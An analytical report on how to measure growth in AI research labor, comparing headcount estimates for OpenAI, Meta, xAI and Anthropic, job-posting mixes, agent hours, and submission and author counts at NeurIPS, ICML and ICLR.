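Outside estimates of OpenAI's headcount range from about 40% below the press count to more than twice as high. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 people in June 2026. TrueUp, a technology jobs site, shows 7,000 on a page that mentions board appointments from July 2026. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), by the sales software company Unify, gives 2,659 in April. Press reports from the same months give 4,500.

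Some of these numbers have visible problems. Unify's page places 5,012 employees in New York, nearly twice its own total for the whole company. Revelio Labs assigns its 10,021 people to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that reported a single employee on its 2024 tax return, and classes it as a financial services company. A second Revelio Labs profile, *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, covers a business unit of OpenAI and lists 464 people in December 2025 with an average salary of $75,500, which would be remarkably low for a frontier lab. Software appears to have assigned people to legal entities by name, without anyone checking the result against what the entities do.

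The firms publish little about their methods, so we can only infer why their totals are usually too high. One of their sources is online career profiles. People who label data for OpenAI through a contractor may name OpenAI as their employer. So may former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and people who merely build products with OpenAI's models. ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, which would make these mistakes more common and could explain why the totals diverged only after 2023. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher figures.

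The press counts could also be too low, because journalists often repeat old numbers, as The Information probably did in July 2026. But at OpenAI's rate of growth, a press count would have to be a full year old to be less than half the true figure, and successive reports from different insiders would all have to be about that old. A delay of a few months is much more plausible, and it would explain only part of the gap.

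The press figure for late 2023 is the strongest reason to trust the lower series. Revelio Labs puts OpenAI at 2,811 employees in 2023, but press reports that November put the staff at 770, about 700 of whom signed the employees' letter. It is hard to believe that everyone covering the crisis missed another 2,000 employees.

### What the disagreement does to the growth rate

Headcount estimates that are always double the true number still give the right growth rate, because the error cancels. The growth rate becomes unreliable when that ratio changes, or when the first and last counts come from different kinds of source.

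Press reports put headcount at 375 in February 2023 and imply 3,300 in September 2025, which is growth of 2.3x a year. Using the compilation's 7,400 as the endpoint instead gives 3.1x a year, and the difference comes entirely from switching sources.

Revelio Labs' own series has the opposite effect. It rises from 2,811 in 2023 to 10,021 in June 2026, or 1.4x to 1.7x a year, depending on the month in 2023 when it begins. The low end of that range matches OpenAI's growth before 2023, so a reader who trusted the series could conclude that ChatGPT hardly changed the pace of hiring. But that conclusion would rest on the 2023 figure, the one number in the series that we can test and that fails badly.

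For the most recent year, the sources agree more closely on growth than on headcount. TrueUp reports 90% growth over 12 months and Revelio Labs 76%, while the press counts give about 90% a year from autumn 2024. If the data firms count the same kinds of extra people each year, their growth rates can be fairly accurate even when their totals are not. Unify is again the exception, with a change of 7.2%.

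The compilation's overall rate of 2x a year for OpenAI comes from a single trend through data that begin in 2015, so it blends the slow years with the fast ones and can't show a change at the end of 2022. Many of the compilation's estimates give only a year, and it assigns those to July 1. Choosing other dates can change a company's growth factor by up to 0.4. Replacing the market-research estimates with Epoch AI's press counts lowers the rate for OpenAI to 1.7x.

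OpenAI's headcount clearly grew faster after 2022, and that conclusion holds despite nearly all of these uncertainties. With the February 2023 count fixed at 375, Unify's low estimate for 2026 gives growth of 1.9x a year and Revelio Labs' high estimate gives 2.7x, both well above the earlier rate of 1.4x. The best estimate of the new rate is 2.2x a year, but the second digit is uncertain.

### Meta

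Meta should be a useful second case because it has run an AI research lab, now called FAIR, since 2013, well before ChatGPT's release. But its research headcount is hard to track because the teams counted as "Meta's AI researchers" have changed every couple of years.

In February 2023 Meta set up a product group for generative AI, separate from FAIR. In mid-2025 it placed both, along with a team of expensively recruited researchers, in a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October it cut about 600 jobs in the division, which left just under 3,000 people, according to press reports. The division must have had around 3,600 people before the cuts and lost about a sixth of them.

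Those two October numbers can be compared with each other, since they describe the same division a few days apart, but not with earlier counts of FAIR. The division includes people who build products and infrastructure, while FAIR was a research lab, so comparing them would count a reorganization as growth, much as the Google Brain merger does for DeepMind. The ranking of labs by size also depends on which staff are counted. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts Meta's AI staff below Anthropic's 2,300 in September 2025, a month before press reports put the new division at well over 3,000.

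The layoffs are also a poor measure of Meta's total effort. Employees cut from one division may find jobs elsewhere in the company, and Meta spared its newest team of researchers while cutting the others.

Epoch AI's database doesn't fill the gap. In September 2025, 16 of its 40 staff counts named a particular division, and a later version had 51 counts but still only 16 that did. The new counts seem to be mostly for whole companies. Those are easier for journalists to obtain, but they don't show how many AI researchers Meta has, because researchers are a small part of its workforce.

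### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can't show whether growth changed after 2022, because it didn't exist until 2023. It announced itself that July with a team of 12, so its early growth factors, like Anthropic's, mostly reflect a small starting point.

Two corporate deals make xAI's later headcounts hard to compare with its earlier ones. In March 2025 xAI merged with X (formerly Twitter), so a headcount for the combined business includes the social network's staff. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the merged company, and Epoch AI now lists the AI developer as SpaceXAI. Counts of xAI alone, from before March 2025, can go in one series. Any later count needs a note on which employees it covers.

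Even a headcount of xAI's AI business alone would need careful interpretation, because the company has employed many data annotators, who write and grade training examples for its models. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 of roughly 1,500 annotators. Other labs buy much of this work from outside suppliers, whose workers don't appear in the labs' headcounts.

Suppose a lab directly employs 600 engineers and researchers and 1,500 annotators. If it dismisses 500 annotators, its headcount falls 24%, from 2,100 to 1,600, but it loses no researchers. If it had hired the annotators through a supplier, its headcount would have been 600 throughout. xAI's headcount is therefore best compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's after excluding annotators, but public reports rarely count them separately.

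## How much of the labs' staff growth is in research

The growth rates for OpenAI and Anthropic in the last two sections cover all employees. The more the research share of staff has fallen as both companies built up their businesses, the more these rates overstate the growth of research staff.

Take an illustrative lab whose headcount grows 2.4x a year for three years while its research share falls from 60% to 40%. Its research staff grows by

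$$2.4 \times \left(\frac{40}{60}\right)^{1/3} \approx 2.1$$

a year. If the lab started with 100 employees, it would end with about 1,380, and its researchers would go from 60 to about 550. Losing a third of the research share sounds drastic, but over three years it takes only 0.14 log points a year off a growth rate of 0.88. When headcount is growing this fast, the research share has to collapse before research growth looks ordinary.

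### What the labs advertise

Most of the public evidence on the labs' mix of jobs comes from their hiring pages. For the Epoch AI study *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers in early March 2026. They sorted the roles by function, including go-to-market roles (sales and helping customers adopt a product). For OpenAI and Anthropic, they also compared some of the shares with those of a year earlier.

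| Share of open roles | Anthropic, early 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, early 2025 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Go-to-market roles that help customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Go-to-market had become the largest category at both companies. Much of the increase was in technical staff, such as solutions architects and "forward deployed engineers", who fit the lab's models into a customer's business. Anyone counting engineers by job title could easily mistake them for research staff.

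The study has no research share for 2025, but the other numbers allow a rough guess. Jobs outside go-to-market fell from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's openings and from 82% to 72% of OpenAI's. If research stayed a constant share of those jobs, it made up about 14% of Anthropic's openings and 8% of OpenAI's in early 2025. On that assumption, research was already a low share of openings before the past year's increase in sales hiring, which lowered it only a little further.

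Google DeepMind looks quite different because Google's existing sales organization sells DeepMind's models. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter post, counts 36% of DeepMind's openings as research and 6% as go-to-market. DeepMind's total headcount is therefore probably a better guide to its research staff than OpenAI's or Anthropic's is to theirs, but it is still imperfect, since the post also lists 20 open product jobs there, all for the Gemini app.

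That post counted only seven research openings at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson's numbers imply around 50. They put OpenAI's 21 chip-design openings at 3% of the total, which implies about 700 openings, and 7% of those were in research. Some of the difference may be real, but much of it must come from how each count sorts jobs. The post also puts go-to-market at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, using a category that explicitly includes marketing and partnerships. A change measured with one method, such as the rise from 18% to 28%, is more trustworthy than the level in any single count.

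The go-to-market share may have stopped rising in the spring. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an unsigned analysis of job descriptions from May 2026, puts it at 29% for OpenAI. It lists 130 go-to-market roles at Anthropic, which works out to about 30% of the company's openings. Both shares are within about a point of the March figures, but the source is weak and uses its own job categories.

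Epoch AI's daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings suits this question much better than two snapshots a year apart, because it can show when each posting went up and came down, which matters when estimating hires from openings.

### Why a share of openings is not a share of staff

Research could make up 7% of OpenAI's openings and a far larger share of its employees. One reason is that openings reflect whom a lab wants to hire now, while it may have hired most of its staff when it wanted a different mix. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, half of them in research, and doubles in size. If only 12% of the 1,000 new employees are researchers, the lab ends up with 620 researchers out of 2,000 employees, or 31%. Its research staff would have grown by 24% and its total headcount by 100%.

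Anthropic has published figures that show this lag for junior technical staff. They come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), and 박정환's Korean summary of the full study (2026) gives the shares up to June 2026. Juniors made up 6% of technical openings, 9% of technical hires and 14% of technical employees, so an estimate based only on openings would have put their share of the technical staff at less than half its true level.

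Openings are also an unreliable guide to hires. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single "Research Engineer" listing might produce one hire, ten or none. How long each advertisement stays up matters too. For each type of job,

$$\text{hires per month} = \frac{\text{open listings} \times \text{hires per listing}}{\text{months each listing stays open}}.$$

In a made-up example, a lab has 10 research listings and 30 sales listings. Each research listing stays up for one month and leads to three hires, while each sales listing stays up for two months and leads to one. The lab then hires 30 researchers and 15 salespeople a month, so research is a quarter of its listings but two thirds of its hires. Listings could just as well overstate research's share of hires if research jobs are harder to fill.

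Labs don't advertise every job they fill. The newsletter post suggests three reasons why OpenAI advertised so few research jobs: its research teams were full, it was recruiting privately, or it had moved on from research to building products. The author leans toward the last. But well-known researchers seldom get their jobs by answering an advertisement, and OpenAI was competing for them with Meta, which made very large offers to individuals, so private recruiting probably explains part of the shortfall in research postings.

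A department called "research" may leave out some research staff, because a lab may list an engineer who builds training systems under infrastructure or software.

### Direct evidence on the research share

The labs rarely say how many of their employees do research. For OpenAI, the most useful number is still the August 2022 estimate of 145 researchers, about half the organization. Research was presumably well over half of OpenAI's work in 2019, but the only basis for this is OpenAI's description of itself as organized around capabilities, safety and policy, and policy work isn't necessarily research on models.

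For Anthropic, the closest substitute is the share of employees in technical departments. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the workforce study at length, reports that this share fell from 61% to 56%. Technical hiring kept growing, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster.

Correcting for the fall in the technical share lowers the growth rate only slightly. Anthropic's headcount grew about 2.7x a year between the two dates in its stock-market filing. If the technical share fell from 61% to 56% over a year, or over the 15 months covered by the study's figures on junior staff, technical staff grew about 2.5x a year. Since the company roughly tripled in a year, a little over half of the people it added must have been technical.

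Technical staff also includes engineers who build products, so the research share could have fallen further. A drop of a third would mean that researchers went from, say, half of technical staff to 36%. That could happen at a company expanding a product as quickly as Anthropic has expanded Claude Code, its programming tool, but it would be a big shift in about a year.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic says the technical share has declined because business departments naturally expand as a company grows and because coding tools now let non-technical employees write software themselves. When those employees write software, the technical share can fall even if the company is doing no less technical work per employee.

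Public staffing data is most limited for Google DeepMind. Its job openings suggest a research-heavy staff, but they don't show what share of staff worked in research in 2018 or 2022, or what the share is today.

### How far OpenAI's research share would have to fall

OpenAI is the lab whose total headcount clearly grew faster after 2022, so the research share matters most there. Its headcount rose 12-fold between February 2023 and March 2026, from 375 to about 4,500. At its earlier growth rate, it would have risen 2.8-fold. To cancel the whole acceleration, the research share would have had to fall to just under a quarter (2.8/12) of its starting level.

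If half of the staff did research in February 2023, as in the estimate from the previous August, the break-even share is about 12%. The table assumes that half, about 188 researchers, as the starting point and shows how fast research staff would have grown for several possible research shares in March 2026.

| Research share, March 2026 | Research staff | Researchers among the people added | Growth factor per year |
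|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,250 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 1,800 | 39% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 1,350 | 28% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 900 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 12% | 540 | 9% | 1.4 |
| 7% | 315 | 3% | 1.2 |

The third column makes a fall from 50% to 12% in three years look less far-fetched. OpenAI would have reached the break-even point if about 9% of its net additions since February 2023 were researchers, and research made up 7% of its openings in March 2026. If that 7% applied to everyone added over the three years, OpenAI would now have about 480 researchers, and its research staff would have grown by just 1.35x a year, no faster than its headcount did before ChatGPT.

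The 7% figure is very likely too low to use this way. It describes one moment at the end of the period, when OpenAI was hiring heavily for sales, and it leaves out private recruitment and research engineers whose jobs are listed under other headings. A research share between 20% and 40% seems more plausible, which would put growth at 1.7x to 2.1x a year. But this estimate depends on judgment about what the postings omit, and a count of OpenAI's researchers from any month of 2026 would be much better evidence.

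The comparison also assumes that the research share stayed constant before 2023, which favors the skeptical view that research staff growth did not accelerate. Suppose the share was 75% in March 2019 and fell to 50% by February 2023. Research staff would then have grown about 1.26x a year in the earlier period, compared with 1.4x for headcount. In that case, OpenAI's research share would have had to fall below 9% by March 2026 to erase the acceleration. A research share that fell in both periods lowers both growth rates, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects either rate alone.

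### AI agents and the people who direct them

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code, have the opposite effect to a falling research share, because no headcount includes their work. Wilmers and colleagues had unusually good data on this, combining employment records with logs of AI use, measures of output for different jobs, staff surveys, Slack and calendar records, and interviewers' scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees.

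Anthropic now hires relatively few junior staff for technical work, which is the study's main result on hiring. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. 박정환 reports that the junior share barely changed outside the technical departments. In January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began to question whether they needed junior technical staff, and by April engineering and research teams had given less priority to hiring at the lower grades.

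The number of junior staff could still have grown with these shares. If technical staff roughly tripled over the period, the number of juniors doubled and the number of more experienced employees rose about 3.3x. Total headcount therefore slightly understates the growth of experienced labor.

In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers at Anthropic said they were hiring less because of AI. Machine-learning managers are the closest to research. If they are right, AI has slowed the growth of research headcount by reducing the number of people the research needs, so slower headcount growth doesn't mean that research expanded more slowly. The survey doesn't show how many jobs were involved, and overall hiring was still very fast.

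By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1. Both ratios cover only interactive sessions that an employee started, and exclude agents that run entirely on their own. According to 腾讯科技, a Chinese technology outlet, the hours of all agents, including those running on their own, first passed those of employees in March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a second-hand account of a Guardian article, dates this to May instead.

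The ratio of agent hours to employee hours depends heavily on how Wilmers and colleagues counted. They added up the time of every subagent (a helper that an agent starts to do part of a task), so one person running ten subagents in parallel for an hour produces ten agent hours. They included the time an agent spends generating text and using tools, and excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, so the total may include some idle time from shorter waits. For employees, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. At a company where people work 50 hours, the ratio would be 4.8 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

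More importantly, nobody knows how much an agent hour contributes. Suppose that in the research organization it contributes as much as three minutes of a researcher's time. Nineteen agent hours per researcher hour would then add 95% to the research labor supplied by people. If an agent hour contributes only as much as 36 seconds, they would add 19%. Consider an illustrative lab that doubled its research staff in a year, while its agents went from contributing nothing to contributing this much. Its total research labor would have grown 3.9x in the first case and 2.4x in the second. Headcount alone understates the growth in both cases, but the error could be anywhere from modest to huge.

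Measures of output suggest that agents contribute substantially, but they don't show exactly how much. Code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and mid-2026. Because the company was changing in many other ways, Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time, comparing 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose markedly after they started, and the agents' code was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reversed. But the engineers chose when to adopt, so those who expected to benefit most may have gone first. The fivefold rise in commits also doesn't imply a fivefold rise in research, because an engineer who lets an agent make many small changes can raise the count without learning anything new about how to train a model.

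Agents can also stand in for people only up to a point. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If human attention is the bottleneck, adding agents to a fixed group of researchers brings diminishing gains, and the number of researchers still largely determines how much research gets done. Headcount would then remain a useful measure even with agents logging most of the hours.

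Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. The study appeared ten days before Anthropic filed to go public, when the company had an obvious interest in showing how much work its product can do. Outsiders can't check the results because Anthropic released only aggregate figures. The agent hours deserve more caution than the junior shares and the technical share, which come from ordinary personnel records and leave little room for interpretation.

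Agents affect research labor much more at the end of the period than at the beginning. In August 2025, a year before the 6-to-1 ratio, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that engineers were already getting a lot more done with AI. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Spending can't double monthly for long, and much of it may go to low-value tasks, but at that pace AI's contribution could look very different in data collected only six months apart. A research headcount for late 2026 still shows how many people the labs employ to do research, but measuring the amount of research labor now also requires an estimate of what the agents add.

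## Authors of AI conference papers and model reports

Staff counts cover only a few companies, while conference papers cover both universities and industry and go back long before 2018. A person who publishes AI research is presumably doing some, whatever their job title, so the number of unique authors (each person counted once across a set of papers) is a rough count of active researchers. But the relation between papers and people has changed since 2018, in several ways that partly offset each other.

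### Submissions and accepted papers

The three main machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The table below uses NeurIPS and ICLR totals up to 2024 from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics. Later figures come from fact sheets by NeurIPS (2025) and ICLR (2026), except the 2026 NeurIPS number, which comes from *NeurIPS 2026*, an analysis by Sokolov and Kogan (2026) published by the computing company Nebius. ICML's numbers for 2018 to 2023 are the totals its organizers announced at the time, and its 2026 numbers come from ICML (2026).

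| Year | NeurIPS submitted | NeurIPS accepted | ICML submitted | ICML accepted | ICLR submitted | ICLR accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | 2,473 | 621 | 1,013 | 337 |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 1,427 | 3,424 | 774 | 1,579 | 502 |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 4,990 | 1,088 | 2,594 | 687 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 5,513 | 1,184 | 3,014 | 860 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 5,630 | 1,235 | 3,422 | 1,095 |
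| 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 6,538 | 1,827 | 4,955 | 1,575 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 9,653 | 2,610 | 7,304 | 2,260 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 11,603 | 3,704 |
| 2026 | – | 7,896 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 19,525 | 5,357 |

The sources disagree in places, though never by enough to matter for growth rates. Sokolov and Kogan count 200 fewer accepted papers for ICML 2026 than the organizers do. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* gives 2,944 accepted papers, but ICML (2024) put the number at just over 2,600, so the overview seems to count the talks and spotlights twice. The 2025 ICML figures are from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

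From 2018 to 2022, submissions grew 1.21x a year at NeurIPS, 1.23x at ICML and 1.36x at ICLR. From 2022 to 2025, they grew 1.27x, 1.29x and 1.50x a year. Growth seems to have accelerated at all three conferences, although shorter intervals give a different impression.

| Annual growth in submissions | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 1.40x | 1.42x | 1.60x |
| 2020 to 2022 | 1.05x | 1.06x | 1.15x |
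| 2022 to 2025 | 1.27x | 1.29x | 1.50x |
| 2025 to 2026 | – | 2.04x | 1.68x |

Submissions were already growing very fast before 2020. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) cites a 2018 study that reported increases of 47% for ICML, 50% for NeurIPS and almost 100% for ICLR. Growth nearly stopped during the pandemic, and NeurIPS received fewer papers in 2021 than in 2020. From 2022 to 2025, submissions to all three conferences grew more slowly than from 2018 to 2020. Growth in those years was above the earlier average only because that average includes the pandemic slump.

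Growth in NeurIPS submissions also sped up only slightly when measured over a longer period. Submissions grew 1.22x a year from 2012, when there were 1,397, to 2022, and 1.27x a year over the next three years. OpenAI's headcount growth increased far more, from 1.4x a year to 2.2x.

ICLR's submission deadline falls in the autumn before the conference, so researchers submitted the 2023 papers in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. If the dividing line is moved to the 2023 conference, ICLR grew 1.33x a year from 2019 to 2023 and 1.58x a year from 2023 to 2026. ICLR has the clearest speed-up of the three conferences, but it is also the youngest and began with the fewest papers. Some of its growth probably came from authors who would otherwise have sent their work elsewhere.

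ICML's submissions doubled in 2026, which had not happened in any other year since 2018. The number of people doing machine-learning research is very unlikely to have doubled too.

### Why attendance is a poor substitute

Conference attendance depends mostly on the event's format and location, so it is an unreliable measure of the field's growth. NeurIPS had 8,648 participants in 2018, 22,823 in 2020, when it took place online, and 15,390 in 2022, when people had to travel again. The drop of a third between 2020 and 2022 does not mean that the field shrank. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) warns about this problem and adds that online attendance is hard to measure exactly.

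Location affects conference attendance even without a pandemic. ICLR drew 11,137 participants to Singapore in 2025 and 9,954 to Brazil in 2026, a fall of 11%, while submissions rose 68%. Venue capacity can also limit attendance. In-person registration for ICML sold out for the first time in 2026, at about 20,500 people, so that total partly reflects the capacity of the convention center in Seoul.

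### From papers to people

The number of unique authors $A$ depends on the number of papers $P$, the average number of authors per paper $m$, and the average number of papers per author $k$:

$$A = \frac{P \times m}{k}.$$

A conference with 1,000 papers, four authors on each, and an average of 1.25 papers per author would have 3,200 unique authors. If the number of papers doubled and the average rose to 2 papers per author, the number of unique authors would grow by only 25%, to 4,000.

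In a blog post, *Concluding Thoughts on Reviewing for NIPS 2016*, danieltakeshi (2016) mentions about 6,000 authors on 2,406 submissions to NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2019) counted 15,920 authors on 6,743 submissions, after an effort to merge duplicate profiles. Over those three years, the number of authors grew about 1.38x a year and the number of submissions about 1.41x, so paper counts were a decent guide to growth in the number of people submitting to NeurIPS before 2020.

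*Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers 87,137 papers from 11 conferences between 2014 and 2023, and counts over 13,000 unique authors at NeurIPS in 2023. That figure is not comparable with the 2019 count in this series, because it includes only accepted papers, while the 2019 count includes all submissions. Joining the two would make the community appear to shrink during four years in which submissions nearly doubled.

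Counting lead authors partly avoids the problem of long author lists, since the first name on a machine-learning paper normally belongs to the person who did most of the work. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found 3,836 different first authors on 4,037 NeurIPS papers in 2024, so the number of accepted papers was close to the number of lead authors. If that ratio has been stable, the number of lead authors at NeurIPS grew about 1.28x a year from 2018 to 2022 and 1.31x a year from 2022 to 2026. Nobody has published the ratio for other years, and it doesn't account for people who lead papers at several conferences.

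Shared and inconsistent names make any count of unique authors less accurate. Paper Copilot matches authors by name when it has no identifier for them, so it merges different people who have the same name. This lowers the count and makes some authors look more productive than they are. Shared names occur even within a single paper, such as a runner-up in the 2025 NeurIPS awards that has two authors called Yang Yue. An author who uses two spellings is counted twice, which raises the count.

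### Element AI's talent reports

Element AI, a Montreal software company, made the best-known early attempt to count AI researchers worldwide, in yearly reports from 2018 to 2020. For the first report, it searched LinkedIn and lists of conference presenters. According to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI*, the LinkedIn search was limited to profiles that showed a doctorate finished by 2015 (to allow for work experience), mentioned AI and specific concepts such as deep learning, and listed experience with Python or one of two machine-learning libraries.

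The second report added a count of everyone who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*. The total was about 22,400 people, 19% more than in 2017. Submissions to NeurIPS rose 50% over the same year. So even before the pandemic, the most fashionable conferences grew much faster than the wider population of authors, and NeurIPS growth is not a reliable measure of the field's growth.

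In 2020 the company changed its method again, replacing conferences with arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review, because conferences have limited places and so don't fully capture growth (Element AI, 2020). The reason is sensible, but the change ended the comparable series after two years.

The figures for Canada show the effect of such changes. The 2018 report found 1,154 high-level profiles there. The 2020 report, according to BetaKit's *Canada punches above its weight with AI researchers*, found 367 AI researchers, in a worldwide total of 477,956 people working in the AI industry. Canada's count fell by two thirds because the earlier report included anybody with the right doctorate and skills, while the later one put most people in other roles and kept "researcher" for a narrow group. The worldwide total is more than twenty times the 22,400 authors in 2018, but the difference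 does not measure the field's growth, since most people in the total work in AI without writing papers.

### More papers per person

The strongest evidence on output per person concerns professors. Chen and colleagues used CSRankings, a public database of computer science departments and their publications, to calculate AI papers per "effective" faculty member. A professor who works in $n$ areas adds $1/n$ to the faculty count of each, so no one is counted several times. Over the decade to 2024, the number of effective AI faculty nearly doubled, and papers per faculty member doubled to more than 4.5 a year.

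On those numbers, growth in the number of people accounts for about half of the growth in papers, measured in log points, and output per person accounts for the other half. Taken literally, the number of professors grew by only about 8% a year. But professors are a small part of the workforce, and one who takes on three more doctoral students will sign more papers without working any faster. Some of the apparent gain in output per professor must therefore be growth in the number of students. Paper counts overstate the growth in people, but by less than the faculty figures imply.

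A few authors publish many papers. Azad and Banu found more than 250 people with at least five papers at NeurIPS in 2023, and one person with over 80 across the 11 conferences. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, about 1% of authors were named on more than half of the papers that year. These people barely affect a count of unique authors, which includes each person once regardless of how many papers they publish.

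Conference rules also affect the counts. IJCAI, an older general AI conference, limits each author to eight submissions, and Azad and Banu credit this limit for its stable number of papers. Its number of authors also leveled off while those of rival conferences kept rising, so a flat author count at one conference can result from its policies even while the field grows.

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) attributes the surge in submissions partly to funding, which often depends on frequent papers at top venues. This pressure existed before 2022, so it would bias growth upward in both periods and distort the comparison between them less than a cause that appeared halfway through.

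### Writing help from language models

Language models make it quicker to draft a paper, fix its English and write the code for its experiments, so each researcher can submit more. Hardly anyone could use them this way before ChatGPT, so they inflate growth only in the later period and can make a steady workforce look like one whose growth is accelerating.

Conference organizers have caught some misuse of AI. ICLR (2026) reports that during its 2026 review process it searched submissions for references to papers that don't exist, and at least three people checked the references in each flagged submission by hand. It rejected 779 submissions without review for this and other violations. NeurIPS required position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, to be "substantially human-written". Sokolov and Kogan report that it rejected 178 of 969 after a check for AI text.

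These rejections explain very little of the growth. ICLR's submissions rose 1.68x in 2026, and would have risen about 1.64x without desk-rejected papers in either year. The 18% rate for position papers probably doesn't carry over to ordinary research papers, since opinion pieces are much easier to generate. Legitimate use of AI by people who now write four papers instead of three matters more for headcount, but no detector measures it.

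Reviewer numbers give a hint of how much submissions per author have grown. ICLR's submissions rose 68% in 2026, while its reviewers rose 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. If the number of authors had grown at the same rate as the number of reviewers, submissions per author would have risen by more than 40% in one year. Su and Su likewise write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions are growing exponentially while the pool of good reviewers grows much more slowly.

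Reviewer numbers are not a reliable proxy for author numbers, however, because conferences recruit as many reviewers as they think they need. The number of NeurIPS reviewers grew faster than submissions, from about 4,500 in 2019 to 21,921 in 2025, but this doesn't show that papers per author fell. Based on the ICLR comparison, output per person likely rose in 2026, but 40% is only a guess at how much.

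Language models can also inflate the number of authors. A software engineer who would never have finished a paper without one may now submit one. An established researcher who had trouble writing in English may also now submit a paper, which makes the number of authors a more accurate count of researchers.

### Longer author lists

If papers have more authors than they used to, paper counts understate the growth in headcount. Author counts can overstate it if teams start naming helpers as authors instead of thanking them in a footnote.

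The longest author list in Hugging Face's dataset for NeurIPS 2019 has 21 names, and the longest in its dataset for ICML 2026 has 59. Maximums exaggerate the trend toward longer lists, since a conference with four times as many papers is more likely to include an unusually long one.

Sokolov and Kogan found that 7% of NeurIPS papers and 14% of ICLR papers in 2026 had ten or more authors. Among papers on AI agents, the shares were 21% and 42%. As research moves toward agents and other projects that need large teams, the average number of authors per paper will rise even if teams in each subject stay the same size. The number of people who appear as authors will also rise, which can be mistaken for growth in the workforce.

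### Industry's share

Industry's share of AI papers depends on what one counts. Ahmed and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one industry author, up from 22% in 2000. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which covers AI publications of every kind, attributed about 7% of those published in 2023 to industry and about 85% to universities, whose share had barely changed in ten years.

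Most of the gap arises because companies concentrate on the leading conferences and because Ahmed and colleagues count a paper as industrial even if five of its six authors are academics. Their figure is therefore an upper limit on industry's share of authors at those venues. The low figure includes many journal articles that have little to do with building better models. Universities have long led by this broad measure. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* found that they were the largest source of peer-reviewed AI papers in every major country and region.

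The share of papers with an industry author rose from 22% to 38% over 20 years, or only 0.03 log points a year, so the number of these papers grew about 3% a year faster than the number of papers overall. Industry's role grew steadily, but far too slowly to account for labs doubling their staff each year. The series ends in 2020, too early to show an effect of ChatGPT.

Affiliation counts for single companies are more current but messier. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists 309 entries for Google and 152 for DeepMind, and its *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview* lists 503 and 183. The combined total rose 49% in a year, while the number of accepted papers rose 33%. At ICML in 2024, Google had 580 entries, still ahead of Tsinghua University's 363, but fewer per accepted paper than it had at NeurIPS in 2020. The lower ratio might mean that universities were growing faster than Google,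 that Google was publishing less, or only that the two conferences attract different people. Authors also enter their affiliations as free text, and Lodha's *ML Publication Trends* (2025) names unstructured data as the main challenge in a similar analysis.

Most conference authors work outside the frontier labs, so the number of conference authors could grow 1.3x a year whether the labs' research staff grew 1.1x or 2x a year.

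### Labs that publish less

Frontier labs have also become more secretive, which removes their researchers from the count. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its March 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

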